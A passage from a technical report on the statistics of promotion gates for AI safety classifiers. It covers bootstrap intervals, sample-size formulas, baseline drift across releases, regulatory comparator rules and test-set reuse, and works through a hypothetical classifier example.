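F1 needs a different method because it isn't an average of item scores. Addagada gives Semalith's F1 of 0.538 on ToxicChat an interval from 0.524 to 0.552, using a formula for simple proportions and counting all 4,793 prompts. But most of those prompts are harmless ones that the classifier correctly passed, and these don't count toward F1. If about 7% of the prompts are toxic and precision is similar to recall, the interval should be about three times as wide, from roughly 0.49 to 0.58.

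The bootstrap can handle such measurements by using the existing test set to imitate fresh ones. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages over many items, but appropriate for more complicated measurements. To compare two classifiers on F1:

1. Draw items at random from the test set until the new set is as large as the original. Return each item after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. If the items come in groups, draw whole groups.
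2. Look up both classifiers' stored verdicts on the drawn items.
3. Calculate each classifier's F1 and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, as Young did for accuracy. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Both classifiers have to use the same drawn items each time, or the comparison loses the benefit of pairing.

Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate must also allow for noise in the thresholds, which are themselves estimates. In the matched comparison described earlier, the team sets each threshold so that 100 of 50,000 harmless requests are flagged. By chance, the true false positive rate at that threshold could be anywhere from about 0.16% to 0.24%. In the invented case, the incumbent gained 1.4 points of recall when its false positive rate rose from 0.20% to 0.22%, so noise in the threshold could easily cause a larger error in recall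 than the 0.63-point standard error from the harmful prompts.

Each bootstrap round should therefore also redraw the harmless requests, use them to reset both classifiers' thresholds, and then calculate recall. Using the same harmless requests for both classifiers cancels some of the noise. If the company has already fixed the thresholds for release and wants to compare recall at those thresholds, it can keep them and use the paired formula.

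The bootstrap can't show errors that the test set doesn't contain. Semalith flagged none of the 208 harmless AgentHarm prompts, so every redrawn set would also have a false positive rate of zero, and the interval would have no width. An exact formula for proportions is better in this case. The bootstrap also can't correct biased labels or represent kinds of attack that the team never collected.

### The best of several baselines

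The highest of several noisy baseline scores tends to be too high, which is a problem if a team uses it as the score to beat. Møllersen and Holsbø illustrate this with classifiers that guess the results of 20 coin tosses. One such classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent classifiers will do so.

With five equally good baselines and independent errors, the top score overstates their true recall by about 1.16 standard errors on average. At a recall of 90%, that is the 0.8 points mentioned earlier. A candidate with the same true recall would beat all five only about one time in six. The bias is smaller when the baselines share test items, because their errors are then correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 0.8 standard errors. It also shrinks if one baseline is clearly better than the rest.

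This bias makes the gate too strict, whereas picking the luckiest of many candidates makes it too lenient. The simplest remedy is to compare the candidate with each baseline separately, item by item, and apply the margin set for that baseline. If the team wants to use only the strongest baseline, it should choose that baseline using other data, then measure it again on the gate's test set.

Publishing a ranking of all the classifiers requires more care. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their order need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. A gate that requires the candidate to pass against every baseline doesn't need that correction.

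## How many test examples does the decision need?

The number of test prompts needed depends mainly on the margin and on how often the two classifiers disagree, so 2,000 prompts can be more than enough for one condition and far too small for another. A team that has set its margins can therefore work out the test size before collecting any prompts.

### The formula for a permitted loss

Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline and the gate has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. The number of items needed is

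n = (z_α + z_β)² × d / m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of discordant items, which one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Both are fractions, so 2 points is 0.02. The value of z_α comes from the significance level and z_β from the power. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842, which makes the first factor 6.18.

The formula follows from the paired standard error, which is √(d / n) when there is no true difference. The gate passes the candidate if the measured difference, minus 1.645 standard errors, is still better than the permitted loss. If the permitted loss equals 1.645 standard errors, a candidate equal to the baseline passes only half the time, because chance puts its measured difference below zero half the time. If the permitted loss is 0.842 standard errors larger, the pass rate rises to 80%.

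| Measurement | Margin | Discordant items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 points | 10% | about 1,550 harmful prompts |
| Recall | 1 point | 10% | about 6,200 harmful prompts |
| False positive rate | 0.05 points | 0.1% | about 25,000 harmless requests |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of test examples needed, while halving the rate at which the two classifiers disagree only halves that number. The harmless set therefore has to be large because its margin is small, even though the classifiers rarely disagree on harmless requests.

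All these numbers assume the candidate's true loss is zero. If the candidate is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the gap between the true loss and the margin is only 1 point, and the required number of prompts rises from 1,550 to about 6,200. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin should fail no matter how large the test set is.

To plan for a gain, the team replaces the margin with the expected gain. With the 8% disagreement in the invented case, the team needs about 2,200 harmful prompts to show a true gain of 1.5 points and about 4,900 to show a gain of 1 point. With 2,000 prompts, the company had about a 77% chance of detecting a true 1.5-point gain. Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference between language models takes 969 questions, using a stricter two-sided test and assuming the equivalent of 11% disagreement.

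Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the same formula to check whether a model stored at lower precision still performs like the original. This is harder to prove, because the difference has to stay within the margin in both directions. Even when the two models perform equally, chance can push the measured difference past either limit, so the number of items from the formula gives only about 60% power. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more items. A promotion gate only has to rule out a loss, so the formula works as stated.

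### Finding the disagreement rate

The best estimate of the discordant share, d, comes from the team's own earlier releases or from a pilot of a few hundred items. A team with neither can use the limits on d in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on trials that give two medical tests to the same patients. If both classifiers have 90% recall, d lies between 0 and 18%, the share that two classifiers with unrelated errors would produce. At 18%, a 2-point margin needs about 2,800 prompts.

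Singh measured disagreement in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median was 12%, and the middle half ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A test's difficulty was a poor guide to how often models disagreed. GPQA, a very hard set of science questions, needed 749 items at a 2-point margin, while the easier MMLU needed 2,164 because models disagreed on it more. I expect safety teams to need their own figures, because these were question-answering tests and a retrained classifier may differ from its predecessor more than a compressed model differs from its original.

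A small difference between two systems is also more convincing when they rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, treats a 3-point gain as more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the systems with the 3-point gap disagreed less often.

Standard sample-size calculators can be misused for paired comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five formulas and tools on an example with accuracies of 65% and 60%, where the correct answer was 1,028 items. Three of the five gave 515 when the user started with the sample size for two separate groups and applied a common adjustment for pairing. Calculating the sample size directly from the discordant share avoids this mistake.

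The formula also assumes independent prompts. With groups of related prompts like those in the earlier example, the test would need about 8,500 prompts instead of 1,550. Grouping also affects large benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten were too close to separate reliably. Treating the 14 subjects as groups raised that number to six.

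If a classifier's verdicts vary from run to run, running each prompt several times can reduce the number of prompts needed. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Extra runs don't help if the classifier always gives the same verdict on a given prompt.

### When there are only a few disagreements

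A small test set can make a real difference impossible to detect. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, reports that an exact paired test needs at least six discordant items (items that only one of the two systems gets right) to reach significance at the 5% level, even if they all favour the same side. Five are too few because five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. On a benchmark of 60 tasks, six items make a 10-point difference. A method that fixed 5% of the tasks and broke none would pass the test only 7.9% of the time.

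*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates that with 20 disagreements, the true split must be about 80 to 20 for the test to have 80% power. On a set of 200 prompts, that split is a 6-point difference in recall. The protocol's software reports "insufficient sample" for any subgroup with fewer than 25 pairs of prompts. A promotion gate could do the same for small languages, provided that the label leads to more data collection and doesn't count as a pass.

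### Errors too rare to appear in the test

Testing against an absolute ceiling, such as a false positive rate below 0.1%, requires a different calculation, because a good classifier may make no errors on the test. Semalith made no errors on 208 harmless prompts, and Addagada calculated an upper limit of 1.8% on its false positive rate using Wilson's method, which gives sensible limits even when the count is zero. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would make no errors on 208 of them about 12% of the time.

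If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided upper bound of roughly 3/n, so getting the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean results. Using the upper end of Wilson's two-sided interval instead would take about 3,840. The gate should specify the method in advance, since a team could otherwise pick whichever one lets its candidate pass.

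A single error raises the requirement considerably.

| False positives in the test | Harmless items needed to put the rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

With exactly 3,000 items, a classifier therefore passes only if it makes no errors. One with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the ceiling, would pass only 22% of the time. With 10,500 items and up to five errors allowed, its chance of passing rises to 57%.

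The same arithmetic applies to misses. A classifier has to catch about 300 out of 300 test prompts in a serious category to show that it misses fewer than 1% of such prompts. Each bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and Semalith did far worse on the harmless items in BeaverTails.

### The cost of requiring every condition

The 80% power in these calculations applies to each test separately, but a candidate has to pass all of them. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, a paper on clinical trials, gives the example of a drug that must succeed on two independent outcomes. If each test has 80% power, the trial as a whole has 64%. With five independent tests, overall power falls to 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the gate would reject about two out of three candidates that should pass.

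For a deserving candidate to pass all five tests 80% of the time, each test needs a power of about 96%. The first factor in the formula then rises from 6.18 to about 11.3, so every test set has to be about 82% larger. The number of harmful prompts, for example, rises from 1,550 to about 2,800.

Correlation between the test results changes the joint power. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* calculates it from the joint normal distribution of the test statistics, and the same method gives these figures for five tests with 80% power each:

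| Correlation between every pair of tests | Chance that a deserving candidate passes all five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 80% |

Overall recall and recall in one category are positively correlated if they share prompts, because a lucky draw helps both. Recall and the false positive rate come from separate items, so their errors are independent when the thresholds are fixed. If the team sets the thresholds from a sample of traffic, the errors can be negatively correlated, because a threshold that is slightly too low makes recall look better and the false positive rate look worse. Planning for zero correlation is usually safe, but a matched comparison may need more items than that assumption implies.

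The tests don't all need the same power. *Blinded sample size re-estimation* divides the overall power between the tests of sensitivity and specificity, and a safety team can do the same so that it needs fewer of its scarcest prompts. With three independent conditions and a joint power of 80%, each test needs about 93% power if all three are equal. At that power, testing a 3-point margin on recall outside English takes about 1,070 prompts, assuming 10% disagreement. If the other two tests have 99% power, the language test needs only about 82% power and about 720 prompts. The harmless set would have to grow to about 63,000 prompts at 0.1% disagreement, but harmless requests are much easier to find than harmful ones in Yoruba.

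### Labelling only the disagreements

Labels often cost more than running the classifiers, and most of them don't help the team determine which classifier is better. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed with this in mind. It tests each new version of a model against a written condition, such as being at least 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one, and calculates how many labels the test needs.

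The system's basic method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without assuming anything about how the scores vary within their range. To measure one model's accuracy to within ε, with a risk δ of being wrong, it requires

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Measuring a score to within one point at 99.99% reliability (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.0001) takes just over 46,000 labels. Comparing two models this way would take about 198,000, because each score could then be off by only half a point.

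Renggli and colleagues reduce this enormously when the old and new models differ on at most 10% of items:

1. Collect a pool of about 21,900 unlabelled items. The pool can be this small because a difference that is zero on 90% of items varies little, and a sharper bound called Bennett's inequality takes advantage of that.
2. Run both models on the pool and check that they differ on no more than 10% of it.
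3. Label only the items on which they differ, about 2,190.
4. Count how often each model was right on those items, and divide the difference by the size of the whole pool.

Items on which the models agree don't need labels, because both models are right or both are wrong, so the difference between them is zero. At five seconds per label, step 3 takes about three hours. Safety labels take longer, and at a minute each the step would take about 36 hours. Much of that labelling is needed because the required reliability is very high. With a 5% risk, 80% power and a 1-point margin, the earlier formula gives about 6,200 items, of which about 620 would need labels.

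Some medical trials save effort in a similar way. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a trial of two scans for blocked fallopian tubes. Every woman had both scans, but the researchers randomised only those whose results differed, because the choice of scan couldn't affect treatment for the rest.

The assumptions behind ease.ml/ci exclude a good deal of what a safety gate needs. Unlabelled items must be cheap and the mix of requests must stay stable, which is doubtful when attackers change their methods. The system's conditions can use only the accuracy of each model and the share of changed predictions, so they exclude F1, the area under the curve and anything that involves a ratio. F1 also doesn't fit the shortcut, because it depends on how many harmful items both classifiers caught or missed, and those are exactly the items that nobody labels. (The system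 also has rules for testing many models on one set, which need more labels.)

Accuracy is a poor promotion criterion for a safety classifier on ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a pool of 21,900 contains only about 22 harmful requests, so accuracy depends almost entirely on false positives. Labelling only the requests on which the two classifiers disagree still allows a more useful comparison. In a million requests, the invented candidate and incumbent would disagree on roughly 1,300. Those labels would show how many more harmful requests the candidate catches and how many more harmless ones it blocks, which is all the company needs to apply its ratio of false blocks to misses. They wouldn't give either classifier's recall, because the total number of harmful requests would remain unknown.

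### The verdict on the invented candidate

The earlier illustrations used 70 disagreements on the harmless requests and 16 on the non-English prompts. Suppose the final item-by-item records show 60 and 20 instead, with the same overall scores.

| Measurement | Items that changed | Change, in points | 90% interval | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 95 gained, 65 lost | +1.5 | +0.5 to +2.5 | Above 0 | Pass |
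| False positive rate | 35 new, 25 removed | +0.02 | −0.005 to +0.045 | Below +0.05 | Pass |
| Recall outside English | 8 gained, 12 lost | −2.0 | −5.7 to +1.7 | Above −3 | Unresolved |

The false positive rate passes narrowly. Even with 50,000 requests, a candidate whose false positive rate truly rose by 0.02 points would pass that test only about 61% of the time.

Recall outside English is unresolved because the true loss could be nearly twice the margin, or there could be no loss. The decision is therefore to hold the candidate, keep the incumbent in service and collect more prompts. With 10% disagreement and a 3-point margin, the formula gives about 690 prompts in total. But a gate that allows a second attempt has to test both attempts at the 2.5% level, or the combined risk of a false pass could exceed 5%. The first result is still unresolved at that level, with an interval from −6.4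 to +2.4, and the second attempt needs about 870 prompts.

If the first 200 prompts count towards the 870, the candidate has about a 68% chance of passing if it is truly equal to the incumbent, rather than 80%, because it is already four prompts behind. If it is truly 2 points worse, its chance is about 12%, and the company should expect to retrain it.

The new prompts must not be selected from those the incumbent flagged. On a set of harmful requests that the incumbent caught, its recall would be 100%, and the candidate could not score higher. Translations of a few English prompts would also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

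Before paying for any of this, the company should consider lowering the incumbent's threshold, which brought it within 0.1 points of the candidate's recall in the earlier matched comparison. Confirming a 0.1-point gain would take nearly 500,000 harmful prompts at the present rate of disagreement. Lowering the threshold also couldn't reduce recall outside English, because it only adds flags.

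## Should the baseline stay fixed or move with each release?

When the company promotes a candidate, that candidate becomes the new incumbent. The company could compare the next candidate with the new incumbent, with the original classifier, or with both. Using only one as the baseline can cause harm that builds up over several releases, so no single test will reveal it.

Suppose the company always compares candidates with the latest release, and each candidate truly gains overall recall but loses 1 point of recall outside English. With a 3-point margin and enough prompts for 80% power, such a candidate passes the non-English test about half the time. After six such promotions, recall outside English has fallen from 88% to 82%, and the share of harmful attempts missed there has risen by half, even though every release followed the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Each new drug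 is nearly as good as the last, but after several trials the newest can be much worse than the first.

Suppose the company compares only with its first release, which had 90% overall recall, and later releases raise that to 94%. A candidate with 91% is still better than the first release, so it would pass a large enough test. If promoted, it would let through 600 more harmful attempts a day than the incumbent.

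### Six policies in simulation

Feng and colleagues simulated both problems for medical software. In their simulations, a company proposes a new version at regular intervals, and an automatic policy decides whether to approve it. Versions are measured on specificity and sensitivity, with a margin of 5 points on each. The acceptability rule described earlier also requires a gain on at least one of them. They ran each simulation 50 times under six policies. The table lists specificity and then sensitivity, in per cent.

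| Policy | Proposals get gradually worse: final model | Proposals rise and fall: final model | Proposals improve fast: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every proposal | Omitted | 71.2 / 71.1 | 79.0 / 79.0 |
| Keep the first model | 78.7 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 | 68.2 / 68.2 |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.9 / 71.5 | 80.1 / 80.1 | 77.0 / 77.1 |
| Compare with the first model | 77.8 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 74.9 | 77.8 / 77.9 |
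| Compare with every approved model, fixed error budget | 78.1 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 75.3 / 75.3 |
| Compare with every approved model, renewable error budget | 78.2 / 77.7 | 79.9 / 79.9 | 75.7 / 75.7 |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measurement, which was within the margin, and 1.25 points better on the other. The measurement that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next, so accepting two in a row lowered both measurements by 1.25 points. Over 200 rounds, comparing only with the latest model led to about nine approved updates and a loss of about 7 points on each measurement. Comparing with the first model led to about one approved update and a loss of about 1 point.

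The ranking reversed when the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. After the early gains, even a fairly poor proposal was better than the first model, so the policy that compared only with that model approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, and its performance kept swinging up and down. The policy that compared proposals with the latest model approved fewer than three updates and ended about 5 points higher.

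Comparing proposals with the latest model probably worked well here because the two measurements seem to have moved together. A proposal made during a decline would then have been worse on both, so it couldn't have shown the gain the rule required. If a classifier team's candidates trade one kind of error for another, as Semalith's versions did, its situation is closer to the first simulation.

The choice of baseline mattered much less when the company retrained the same model on more and more data. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96% on both measurements. A cautious policy could miss a small improvement and approve a larger one later, when the difference was easier to detect. The delay still lowered average specificity over the run, from 92.8% when every update went through to 87.9% with comparison to the latest model and 85.8% with either error budget.

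### Comparing with every earlier release

The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose is to compare each candidate with every model approved so far. They count an approval as bad if the new model truly breaks the acceptability rule against even one of its predecessors. Their simpler policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds. This limit is the error budget, and it works as follows:

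1. Give each new proposal a share of the 0.2 as its significance level. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, that is about 1.3% each.
2. Compare the proposal with the approved models at that level, from the oldest to the newest.
3. Stop at the first failure, and approve the proposal only if it passes every comparison.
4. Return the share to the budget once the test has dropped out of the window.

The test needs no further correction for the number of earlier models, because the candidate has to pass against all of them. In effect, no measurement may fall more than one margin below the best value from any earlier release. This prevents small losses from adding up across releases and keeps a candidate from losing an earlier gain.

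Testing at a stricter significance level of 1.3% instead of 5% means each comparison needs about 50% more test items to keep 80% power. The window also can't be too long. If it never ended, the team would keep using up its error budget without renewing it, and even very good candidates would soon have almost no chance of approval.

The second policy lets a developer earn more budget by making real progress. An approved model can become a "benchmark" only if it is better than the previous benchmark on at least one measurement and no worse on any. Each new benchmark adds to the budget. Ordinary approvals add nothing, because otherwise a developer could earn budget by switching back and forth between two models, like the company that alternated between two thresholds in an earlier example.

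Both policies were slow to adopt large improvements. In a simulation where each new version was 4 points better than the model in use on both measurements, average performance over 20 rounds was about 75% to 76% with the error budgets and 77% with comparison to the latest model. All the policies that allowed updates finished at about 80%, so the error budgets only delayed the gains. (The paper's text describes a 4% gap between the final models of two policies, but its results table shows only a smaller gap, in the averages.) For a safety classifier, a delay of a few weeks may be serious if people are already using an attack that the model in use misses.

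### How far the simulations apply

The general pattern should carry over to safety classifiers, but the specific numbers don't. A 5-point margin on specificity would let the invented company's false positive rate rise from 0.2% to 5.2%, which is far too high. Feng and colleagues also designed some of the proposals to provoke failures, so we can't tell from their results how often bio-creep happens in practice. In four of the five sets of simulations, each round brought in at least 200 new labelled cases. Many classifier teams instead reuse one test set, a problem the next section covers.

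The larger difference is that most of the simulations assumed a stable population, and none included attackers. One set let performance change over time. The error budget still worked when every model got better or worse but their relative standing stayed the same. When their relative standing kept changing, the policy approved models that looked better only for a while, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% from never updating the model.

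Attackers can cause this kind of change. A candidate trained on this month's jailbreaks may beat every earlier release until attackers switch to a different technique. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the models' relative performance is reasonably constant before using either policy. A classifier team can do this by running its last few releases on each quarter's new prompts. If a different release performs best every quarter, passing against all of them is little evidence of how a candidate will perform next quarter.

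Running the error budgets forever would mean giving up a lot of performance. The paper suggests that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

### The comparator in medical-device rules

US regulators already let device makers plan some software updates in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a company describes future changes when it first applies for permission to sell the device, and can then make them without a new application each time. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan cover the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The previous edition, from 2024, calls for acceptance criteria set in advance and treats a failure to meet them as a possible deviation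 from the plan.

The 2024 edition also specifies a comparator for the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device's maker has since updated it under a plan, the company must compare its new device with the version from before those updates. An updated version can become the comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

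A company therefore can't let its device get worse over five planned updates and then use the fifth as the baseline for its next application. The baseline moves only after a full review. This rule applies to new applications and doesn't set a baseline for each planned update. It also doesn't solve the second problem, because the older version may be an easy standard to meet if the updates improved the device. The FDA asks for a summary of the changes made under the plan to understand how the device performs now, but it doesn't intend to review those changes again.

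### The reference model in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to meet their legal duties. It covers whole models, not safety classifiers, but the problem is similar because a developer may release many models and a full risk assessment of each one is expensive. The Code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

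The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model meets three conditions relative to a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on capability tests must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", because greater capability means greater risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

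Uncertainty counts against the new model, because the developer has to add a wide safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference. This report earlier criticised the opposite practice of letting a noisy test widen the permitted loss.

The Code also seems to prevent a chain of small declines. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment. A newer model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled the reference apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

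*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation organisation METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, adds that the company should document each of these decisions and the evidence for it. A classifier team would record which baseline it used, why that baseline was still suitable and how much of the permitted loss earlier releases had used up.

### A fixed anchor beside the incumbent

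Comparing with every earlier release is the safest policy in the simulations, but the team has to keep all its old classifiers running, and each new release has to pass more tests than the last. A team can get most of the protection from two baselines, the incumbent and an anchor, which stays the same over many releases.

The hypothetical company can apply the same margins to both baselines. It chose those margins by asking how much extra harm per day it could tolerate, and that limit applies to the total increase across all releases. If the company can accept at most 10,000 more blocked requests a day, six releases that each add 10,000 would exceed the limit. If the current incumbent is the fixed baseline, the false positive rate has to stay below 0.25% and non-English recall above 85%, however many releases there are.

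The anchor matters only from the second promotion onwards, because at the first it and the incumbent are the same classifier. Suppose the company promotes a candidate whose true recall outside English is 86%, 2 points below the anchor. The next candidate may be at most 1 point worse than that, although the margin against the incumbent would allow 3. If the next candidate only equals the new incumbent and disagrees with the anchor on 10% of prompts, the test would need about 6,200 non-English prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the candidate is above the limit. A candidate that regained the lost 2 points would need only about 690. In practice, a team that has used up most of its permitted loss has to recover some of it before it can release another classifier.

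A limit fixed to the anchor can block an improvement. If the incumbent has fallen to 84%, a candidate at 84.8% would fail against the anchor, and users would be left with the worse classifier. The rule should allow a candidate below the limit to be promoted if it is demonstrably better than the incumbent on that measurement and passes all the other conditions. It should also set a date by which a later release must be back above the limit.

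A fixed baseline gets harder to compare against as it ages, because new classifiers usually disagree with it more often. Testing for a 3-point margin takes about 1,030 prompts when the two models disagree on 15% of them, compared with about 690 at 10%.

### Adding up the losses

Instead of rerunning an old anchor, a team could keep a running total of the changes measured at each release and stop when the total reaches a limit. This takes less compute, and may be the only option when a hosted baseline no longer exists. But the total also accumulates the error in each measurement. With 690 new non-English prompts for each release and 10% disagreement, each measured change has a standard error of 1.2 points. After nine releases, the total has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is larger than the limit itself. Running the anchor and the newest candidate on one set of 690 prompts gives a standard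 error of about 1.5 points, even at 15% disagreement.

The running total also tends to be too optimistic. It includes only candidates that passed, and some passed because luck made them look better than they were. A direct comparison with the anchor on new prompts avoids both problems.

### Replacing an anchor

If the anchor never changes, later releases can undo earlier improvements. Suppose recall outside English rises from 88% to 94%. The next three releases could each lose almost 3 points against the incumbent and still stay above the anchor's limit of 85%, leaving recall below the original 88%. The team should raise the anchor after a clear improvement, much as Feng and colleagues do with their benchmarks. As explained earlier, it is hard to prove that a release meets their requirement of no loss on any measurement, so a yearly review can handle releases that are better overall but not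 provably better on everything.

Earlier losses must still count when a team replaces the anchor. If the old anchor had 88% recall outside English with a limit of 85%, and the new anchor has 87%, the limit should stay at 85%, which is 2 points below the new anchor. A team that allows a fresh 3-point loss at every yearly replacement could lose 12 points in four years through a slower form of bio-creep.

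An overlap period, in which the team runs the old and new baselines side by side, makes the change easier to check. Feng and colleagues didn't simulate one, so this procedure is a judgement:

1. Choose the new baselines before testing any candidate against them.
2. Run the old and new baselines on the same new prompts, and record the difference on every measurement in the gate.
3. Set the new limits from those differences, so that the total permitted loss stays the same or gets smaller.
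4. For the next two releases, compare each candidate with both sets. Let the old set decide, and investigate any case in which the new set would have given a different verdict.
5. Retire the old set, but keep its weights and its stored results.

Two releases should be enough to expose a miscalculated limit or a broken parser, but they are too few to prove that the old and new rules are equivalent.

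Sometimes there is no time for an overlap. A supplier may withdraw a hosted baseline at short notice, or a large policy change may leave the old baseline flagging the wrong things. After a policy change, the team should relabel the test items and rescore both baselines. If the old baseline is already gone, the team can keep the old limit as an absolute floor on the same test items until it has chosen a replacement. A deadline like the six months in the EU Code would prevent the temporary floor from becoming permanent.

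## What happens when one test set judges many candidates?

The sample sizes given so far apply to a test set used once, on one candidate. A company that retrains its classifier every few weeks will want to reuse its prompts because new ones are expensive, but reuse can inflate scores in two ways. If the team tests many candidates and keeps the highest scorer, the winning score will be partly luck, even if no result influences how later candidates are built. If the team also uses each result to guide the next candidate, later candidates can become fitted to the particular prompts in the set, which is called adaptive overfitting.

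### Picking the best of many

The highest score among several candidates tends to overestimate that candidate's true performance, just as the highest of several baseline scores does. The table shows the size of the overestimate when every candidate has a true recall of 90% and the candidates make independent errors on 2,000 harmful prompts.

| Candidates tested | Average overstatement of the best score | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test for a gain |
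|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 23% |
| 20 | 1.25 points | 64% |
| 100 | 1.7 points | 99% |

With 20 candidates whose errors are uncorrelated, the winner's score is about 1.87 standard errors, or 1.25 points, too high. That is nearly as much as the invented candidate's 1.5-point gain. As with the baselines, correlated errors reduce the bias, which falls to about 0.9 points at a correlation of 0.5.

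Picking the highest scorer still makes sense if the candidates differ in true recall. When true recall varies as much as the noise does, the best of 20 will look about 1.8 points better than the average candidate, and about half of that lead will be real. The team should keep the winner but retest it on other prompts.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by users' votes on pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers, some of whom had submitted competing models for the company Cohere, entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising,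 but a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck.

The paper is less reliable on how much a company gains by testing more versions, because one passage gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives about 50 points for 20.

### How results shape the next candidate

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on leaderboards that requires no skill at classification. An attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. On 4,000 yes-or-no items, 400 random submissions would raise the final score to about 57%, although the true accuracy would still be 50%.

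*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger effect from a common way of building models. The researchers created 10,000 features that had no connection to the label. A simulated analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a holdout, a separate test set of 10,000 items. A classifier combining 500 of these features scored over 63% on the holdout, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had in effect used the holdout to check 10,000 features, far more checks than a classifier team would make by submitting whole models.

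A team that sees individual results can overfit much faster. If developers read the 170 harmful prompts that a candidate missed and write training examples like them, the next candidate will probably catch many of those prompts. Its recall on the test set will then rise by more than its recall on new prompts.

### Counting the possible histories

If developers learn only whether each candidate passed, there is a limit on how much they can adapt. Renggli and colleagues use this limit in ease.ml/ci to calculate how many labels a reused test set needs:

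1. There is only one possible first candidate. The second depends on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second candidates, then four possible third ones, and so on.
2. Over H tests, this makes 2ᴴ − 1 possible candidates, or roughly 2ᴴ. The team will build only H of them. But if it follows a fixed strategy, even an unwritten one, all of them are settled before anyone draws the test items, so ordinary statistics apply to each.
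3. If each possible candidate gets a risk of δ / 2ᴴ, the chance that the test misleads on any of them is at most δ.
4. With this smaller risk, the Hoeffding formula given earlier becomes

n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

The natural logarithm of 2ᴴ is about 0.69 × H, so the number of labels needed grows linearly with the number of tests. At a tolerance of one percentage point, each additional test requires about 3,500 more labels.

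The table shows the results of this formula for 32 tests with one-point tolerance and 99.99% reliability. The first two figures come from Renggli and colleagues, and the others come from extending their formula to more detailed feedback.

| What developers learn after each test | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63,000 |
| Pass or fail | 157,000 |
| Promote, reject or unresolved | 222,000 |
| A score with 100 possible values | 783,000 |

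Drawing a new set for every test would take about 2 million labels when each test measures one model's accuracy. Comparing two models takes about 642,000 labels with pass-or-fail feedback, but only about 67,000 if the models differ on at most 10% of items.

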